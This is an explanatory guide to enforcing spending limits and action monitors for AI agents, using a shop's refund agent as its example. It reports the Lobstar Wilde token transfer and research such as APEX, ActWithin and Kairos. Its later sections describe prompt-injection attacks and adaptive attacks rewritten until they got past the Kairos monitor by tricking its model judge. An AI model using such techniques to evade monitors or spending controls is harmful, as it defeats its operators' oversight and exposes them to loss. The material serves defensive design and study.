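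The operating system is better suited to blocking direct network connections to the payment company, because this requires no judgement about amounts or purposes.

### The receiving service and a limited account

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends enforcing authorization in the systems that receive an agent's requests "rather than relying on an LLM to decide if an action is allowed". It also calls for complete mediation, which means checking every request that reaches those systems through the agent's tools. Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* similarly tells app developers to have every backend service authenticate, authorize and validate the calls that a model triggers.

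In this guidance, excessive agency means giving a model more power over other systems than it should have. OWASP (2026) ranks it third in the edition of its risk list published in September. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, said in the announcement that expert opinion and incident data agree most clearly on this risk.

If the shop runs the receiving service itself, as it does with its order database, it can build the procedure into that service. It can't do that with the payment company's service, so for payments it depends on the limits the company offers, or on a gateway that is the only component holding the payment credential.

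The shop could also give the agent an account that never holds more than $500. An employee would top it up to $500 each morning, and the payment company would deduct each refund before paying it. The balance then takes the place of *B* − *S* − *R*, and the limit holds no matter which program sends the refunds or how many arrive at once. But the agent must not be able to top up the account or draw on another one, and automatic top-ups must be off. The shop also needs to check whether the balance can go below zero, because with some accounts the company may pay first and collect the difference later.

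An empty account blocks one customer's first refund as well as another's sixth. The shop therefore has good reason to use both a ledger that checks refunds by order, complaint and day, and an account balance that limits the loss if the ledger has a fault.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of its own digital token, LOBSTAR. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had created the agent to see whether it could turn $50,000 into $1 million. A stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to treat his uncle's tetanus. COIN360 values that amount at $300 to $320. The agent tried to send the equivalent in LOBSTAR, but sent about 52.4 million tokens in a single transaction.

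The loss depends on how one values the tokens. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts it at $441,000. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) puts the tokens' value at $250,000 to $450,000 on paper, but the proceeds at only about $40,000 because there were few buyers.

Accounts of the cause differ. ChainCatcher reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent 52,439,283, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. Pash said nobody had manipulated the agent with planted instructions. According to BlockEden.xyz, he blamed a crash, after which the agent had lost the state of its conversation. COIN360 reports that the transfer emptied the agent's balance. A misplaced decimal point would match the full balance only by coincidence, so Pash's explanation seems more likely.

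A check on the payment with a limit of $500 per transfer would have refused to send 52.4 million tokens, whether the cause was arithmetic, lost memory or a sad story about an uncle. It would have allowed the intended gift of about $320, even if the story was false, because by setting that limit the owner would have accepted losses of that size. The check in APort Vault likewise compared payments with a policy and did not use the conversation.

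The check would still have needed a token price from a source the agent couldn't alter, and it would have had to read the number of tokens from the finished transaction. If the agent had misplaced a decimal point, a check that used the agent's own figure would have counted 52,439 tokens and might have approved the transfer. A wallet that held only $500 would have limited the loss without needing a price or a token count.

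Once a blockchain transfer has gone through, the owner can't reverse it and can only hope for compensation. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose that the company providing an agent deposit money in advance and pay users a fixed sum if the agent's records show a broken promise, such as a payment above a cap. Their system found a violation in 63.6 percent of the test runs that contained one, and in 79.8 percent when the agents kept more structured records. Having to pay users gives the provider a reason to enforce its limits, but the excessive payment still goes out, and the fixed sum may be far smaller than the loss.

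### Design principles and tests

The shop can run the tests below with small amounts on a test account.

| Principle | Failure it stops | Test that reveals its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Take the principal from the connection | An agent claims another agent's higher limit | Send a call that names a different agent. The sender's own limit should still apply |
| Refuse actions that nobody has classified | A new tool pays out without a limit | Add a dummy tool with no policy and call it. The call should fail |
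| Read the amount from the request that will leave | A wrong unit or decimal point hides the real sum | Make the agent's stated amount differ from the amount in the request. The check should use the latter |
| Reserve the maximum cost in the same atomic step as the comparison | Parallel workers rely on the same remaining money | With $1 left, send 20 refunds of $1 at once. Exactly one should succeed |
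| Save the reservation before acting | A crash erases money already committed | Stop the program just after it sends a refund, then restart it. The amount should still count |
| Use one idempotency key for each intended action | A retry pays the customer again | Discard the reply to a refund and let every layer retry. The customer should receive one payment |
| Keep the full reservation when the outcome is unknown | A late payment arrives after the program has reused the money | Block all replies. The available budget should fall by the full amount and stay there |
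| Set limits on the call, session, turns and account separately | Many small actions add up, or an agent runs on without paying anybody | Lower one limit at a time and leave the others high. Each should stop the agent alone |
| Store limits and totals where the agent can't write | The agent raises its own limit | Try to change the limit with the agent's credential. The attempt should fail |
| Give the payment credential only to the service that keeps the ledger | A script or command pays directly | Try to pay from the agent's machine without using the service. The attempt should fail |
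| Refuse payments while the ledger is unavailable | An outage removes the limit | Switch the ledger off and request a refund. No money should move |

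## What does enforcement cost, and what can it not prevent?

Reserving each action's maximum cost keeps the shop within its budget, but other actions cannot use the reserved money until that action ends. This ties up little excess money for refunds, because the maximum is the amount the customer will receive. A model call usually costs much less than its maximum, so the ledger may refuse a call that the shop could have afforded.

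### Budget tied up in reservations

Suppose the agent has $1 left for model calls, and each call may cost up to 12 cents but usually costs 2. If the agent starts nine calls at once, the ledger reserves 12 cents for each of the first eight and refuses the ninth, although all nine would probably cost 18 cents in total. If the calls run one at a time, the ledger releases about 10 cents after each, and the agent can make 45 calls before less than 12 cents remains. Over-reservation matters most when many calls run at once or the budget is small.

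Khan's *Token Budgets* compares three ways of estimating a call's cost. The default estimator uses the request's length in bytes and a safety margin of two. Khan summarizes its reservations as four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average was 6.20 times but the median was only 2.51, because a minority of very large reservations pulled the average up. An adaptive estimator had a median of 2.11 times. Counting the tokens directly lowered the ratio to between 1.0 and 1.1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, or three to six minutes for an agent that makes 200 calls in a row.

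By median, the adaptive estimator reserves only about a sixth less than the default. The share of reserved money that the calls used improved more, from 25.5 to 47.5 percent. Direct counting can't predict how long a reply will be, so its ratio is presumably this low only where the input makes up most of the cost.

A smaller safety margin would also tie up less money. On one workload, Khan varied the margin from one to three, and none of the 75 runs exceeded its cap. But for requests with nested tool descriptions, the true count was up to 1.88 times the estimate before the margin was applied, so anyone who dropped the margin could overspend on those requests.

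In a trial with the Rig framework, over-reservation kept an agent from completing about five tasks that its budget could have covered. Under a five-cent cap, the agent completed 22 of 40 small tasks for 4.04 cents, and the library refused the other 18. Each task cost about 0.18 cents, but the library reserved 5.64 times as much, or slightly over a cent, so it refused further tasks when only 0.96 cents remained. Even without over-reservation, the cap would have ruled out the other 13. With a budget of $5, an unspent cent would hardly matter.

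### Hidden reasoning tokens and incomplete bills

Hidden reasoning tokens can make a reservation far too small. Khan puts them at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible reply, so if a ledger reserves money for a 500-token reply, the call could be billed for 3,000 to 25,500 tokens.

The operator can add an allowance for reasoning to each reservation, but a safe allowance ties up a lot of money. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on workloads with extended reasoning. The allowance is smaller if the provider enforces a limit on reasoning tokens. For example, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents to each reservation.

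Settlement has a similar weakness, because the ledger relies on the provider's usage figures for the actual cost. Khan simulated a provider that underreported, running 1,000 sessions for each setting. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 sessions exceeded their cap. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 exceeded their cap, by an average of 138 percent. Correcting the ledger against the true bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23 percent, but this works only if billing data arrives that quickly.

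The operator can avoid relying on usage figures by treating every reservation as fully spent. But if reservations average six times the actual cost, a budget of $60 buys only about $10 of calls.

### Tasks that stop halfway

Even with a good estimate for each call, somebody has to choose a budget for the whole task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. The most expensive of a model's four runs on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. When asked to predict their own token use, the models underestimated it, and their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. Experts' ratings of how difficult a problem was for people also predicted token use only weakly.

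A budget set at the typical cost will stop some tasks before they finish, and the shop still pays for the unfinished work. *TokenCast* (2026) describes forecasts of how many more tokens a task needs, updated as the agent works. Such forecasts could give the agent time to save its results or ask for more money.

The work lost when a cap stops a run may be worth less than its cost suggests. Bai and colleagues found that success rose modestly from a model's cheapest run on a problem to its second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, models more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. An expensive run is thus more likely than a cheap one to be failing, but a cap stops failing runs and nearly finished ones alike.

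Stopping an agent halfway through a task does more damage when its steps change something outside the agent. If the agent cancels a customer's order and then reaches its limit before paying the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. Before the agent starts a group of steps that belong together, the shop should reserve enough of the limit to finish them all.

### What the spending policy blocked in APEX

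In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) measured how a spending policy affects an agent that pays for each request to a data service. They simulated payments through a system like UPI, India's real-time payment network. The policy allowed at most $10 per payment and $100 per day. They ran six scenarios twice each, and the policy reduced spending by 27.3 percent, from $550 to $400.

| Scenario | Requests | Blocked | Reason |
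|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 40 | 20 | Daily budget used up |
| Overspending | 30 | 10 | Daily budget used up |
| Replayed payment token | 20 | 20 | Token already used |
| Invalid payment token | 20 | 20 | Token forged or malformed |
| Token used before it expires | 10 | 0 | – |
| Payment repeated with the same idempotency key | 10 | 0 | – |

Uddin and colleagues report a success rate of 52.8 percent "for legitimate requests", but that figure is the unweighted average of the success rates in six scenarios, two of which consist entirely of attacks and have a success rate of zero. In the other four, 60 of 90 requests (67 percent) succeeded.

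The service still blocked the 40 replayed and invalid tokens when the spending policy was off, so the policy accounts for only 30 of the 70 blocked requests. Most of those 30 were normal requests. In each run of the normal scenario, the agent sent 20 requests of $10 each, with a budget that covered ten. If it had sent 40, the success rate would have been 25 percent instead of 50. The success rate therefore depends on how much work the testers requested, and the saving is just the price of the requests that the policy refused.

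The policy accepted requests in order of arrival until the money ran out. Uddin and colleagues note that a system could instead choose the requests with the most value for the budget, but theirs doesn't. The shop has the same problem with its daily total of $500. Five $100 refunds in the morning leave nothing for a more urgent one in the afternoon, so the shop might reserve part of the total for cases that an employee marks as urgent.

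### When the check is unavailable

A check that fails closed stops all refunds whenever it is down. A ledger that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If every refund also needs an equally reliable gateway and payment company, and the three fail independently, refunds are unavailable for a little over two hours a month.

Refunds can usually wait that long, but failing closed is a harder choice when doing nothing is also dangerous. For example, if an agent can't block a stolen payment card because the check is down, a thief could keep spending. The operator could exempt such protective actions from the check during an outage, as long as they can't be used to move money.

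A dishonest customer can also stop refunds by using up the daily limit, even while the check is working. Per-customer limits make this harder, but someone with several accounts can still do it.

### Harm within the limit

An enforced limit caps the shop's loss but doesn't prevent it. If customers lie about broken kettles and the agent believes them, it can pay out $500 every day, or $182,500 a year, without any payment being refused. The check in APort Vault likewise allowed any payment that its policy permitted.

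A payment can also be small enough to be allowed and still go to the wrong party. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much money an attacker who controls an agent can misdirect when each payment is separately authorized. In its example, the agent has to make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipient and one alternative for each payout, and allows at most one recipient to change. A later business decision redirects only the 12-unit payout to its alternative recipient, but the payouts are due before the settlement service can verify that decision.

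The service has 24 units, makes at most four payments, and accepts only the eight approved combinations of recipient and amount. It also needs a limit on payments to alternative recipients. If that limit is a total amount, it must be at least 12 units, because one approved plan redirects the largest payout. If it is a number of payments, a limit of one is enough. The worst attack under each limit follows.

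| Limit on payments to alternative recipients | Wrongly paid to alternative recipients | Wrongly paid to an original recipient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 12 | 24 |
| One payment | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The count limit reduces wrong payments to alternative recipients from 12 units to 4. Under both limits, the attacker can also send the 12-unit payout to its original recipient, who should no longer receive it. No rule can bring total wrong payments below 16 units as long as the service has to accept every approved plan. The attacker can submit a complete approved plan that redirects a 4-unit payout instead, and the service has no evidence that the business chose a different plan.

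These amounts are the most favourable case for the count limit, because one third is the largest reduction possible with four payouts and one permitted change. Zheng and colleagues calculated reductions of 16 to 17 percent using amounts from simulated bank transactions, in batches of 16 to 64 payments with changes permitted for a quarter of them. On 760 payment sequences from an existing set of test scenarios, the reduction was 2.7 percent. When all the amounts are equal, the two limits perform identically.

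Verifying the current plan before each payment would prevent all of these wrong payments. The payer should therefore delay every payout that can wait for verification and rely on the count limit only for the rest. The count limit also lets an attacker block the genuine correction by using up the one permitted change.

### Holding an action until there is more evidence

A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action has to decide at the moment the agent attempts it, using only what has happened so far. The evidence that the action is harmful may come later. *Kairos* gives the example of an agent that sets up a software project by following an online guide, which tells it to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many honest guides do the same, so refusing the script would break legitimate work. If the monitor allows the script and it later tries to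 send out a private key, the monitor can block the transfer, but the script stays in the project.

The *Kairos* monitor can hold such an action while the agent continues. It writes file changes to a copy that only the agent sees, and merges them into the real files once it approves them. It can also hold an outgoing request and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, for example to read a web page, the monitor has to decide immediately. It also has to decide before anything based on a stand-in reply leaves the machine. In the shop, a message telling the customer that the money is on its way would wait along with the held refund.

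The monitor handles most actions by applying a written policy. It allows an action if the values that determine what the action does, such as the recipient, come from a source the operator trusts, and if the destination may receive the data. Explicit rules can forbid an action outright. The monitor refers all other actions to a judge, which can be a person but was a language model in the tests.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the monitor reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. The agent completed 85.1 percent of ordinary tasks with the monitor and 82.7 percent without it, but each configuration ran only once, so the difference is too small to show an improvement. A strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't approve stopped attacks about equally well, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of ordinary tasks with it. These tests used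 the benchmark's simulated tools, so they are better evidence about the monitor's decisions than about the barrier around a real machine.

Holding an action can interfere with later work. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1 percent of its tasks under attack, compared with a published 55.5 percent for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held action succeeded at 90 percent of their usual rate, and tasks that continued past two or more succeeded at 62 percent. Later steps often need the held action's result, and the agent may have used a stand-in reply to plan as if the action had happened.

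The monitor has to tell the agent when it refuses a held action, because the agent would otherwise continue as if the action had succeeded. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) points out that any refusal also gives the agent information, because it can reveal that something protected exists.

### Fixed rules or a model as judge

Designers disagree about how much of the decision to give to a model. A fixed rule is predictable, as in APort Vault, but it depends only on the facts its author chose. A rule that permits refunds up to $100 applies equally to real and invented complaints, and a stricter rule would deny refunds to many honest customers.

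A model can read the complaint, the order and the agent's earlier steps. In *Kairos*, the agent completed twice the share of ordinary tasks when the strict policy was combined with holding and a model judge. The judge wrongly refused only one action in the ordinary AgentDojo runs. AgentBouncer's agent also solved few tasks without a model to decide the unclear cases.

The judge also reads text that attackers have written. When another model rewrote each attack over six rounds to get past the *Kairos* monitor, 8.8 percent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 percent against an undefended agent. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the attacker's instructions in that document as if the user had approved them. The attacking model's only feedback was whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker who knows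 how the judge works could probably do better. Consulting the judge increased token use by 17.7 percent on ordinary tasks and 33.6 percent under attack.

*Kairos* combines the two approaches by limiting what the judge may decide. On ordinary tasks, the policy released 83 percent of actions without consulting the judge. The judge can't overturn the policy's refusals, and the monitor treats a failed call to the judge as a refusal. However, the tested policies contained no rules that forbid actions outright, because such rules would have blocked known attacks by design. The results therefore don't show how well fixed limits contain a judge that an attacker has deceived.

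For the shop's limits, it is fairly clear which decisions need a fixed rule and which need judgment. A fixed rule should decide whether a refund exceeds the $500 daily limit, because $90 on top of $480 exceeds it whatever the customer says. A model or an employee can better judge whether the kettle was really broken, because that depends on context. If that judge can only choose among refunds that the ledger would accept, customers who deceive it every time still cost the shop at most $500 a day.

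The disagreement is harder to settle for actions whose harm can't be measured in money, such as installing a script or sending a file. A rule can't limit the damage from such actions to a known amount, so the operator has to either refuse much of the agent's useful work or accept a judge that will sometimes be wrong.
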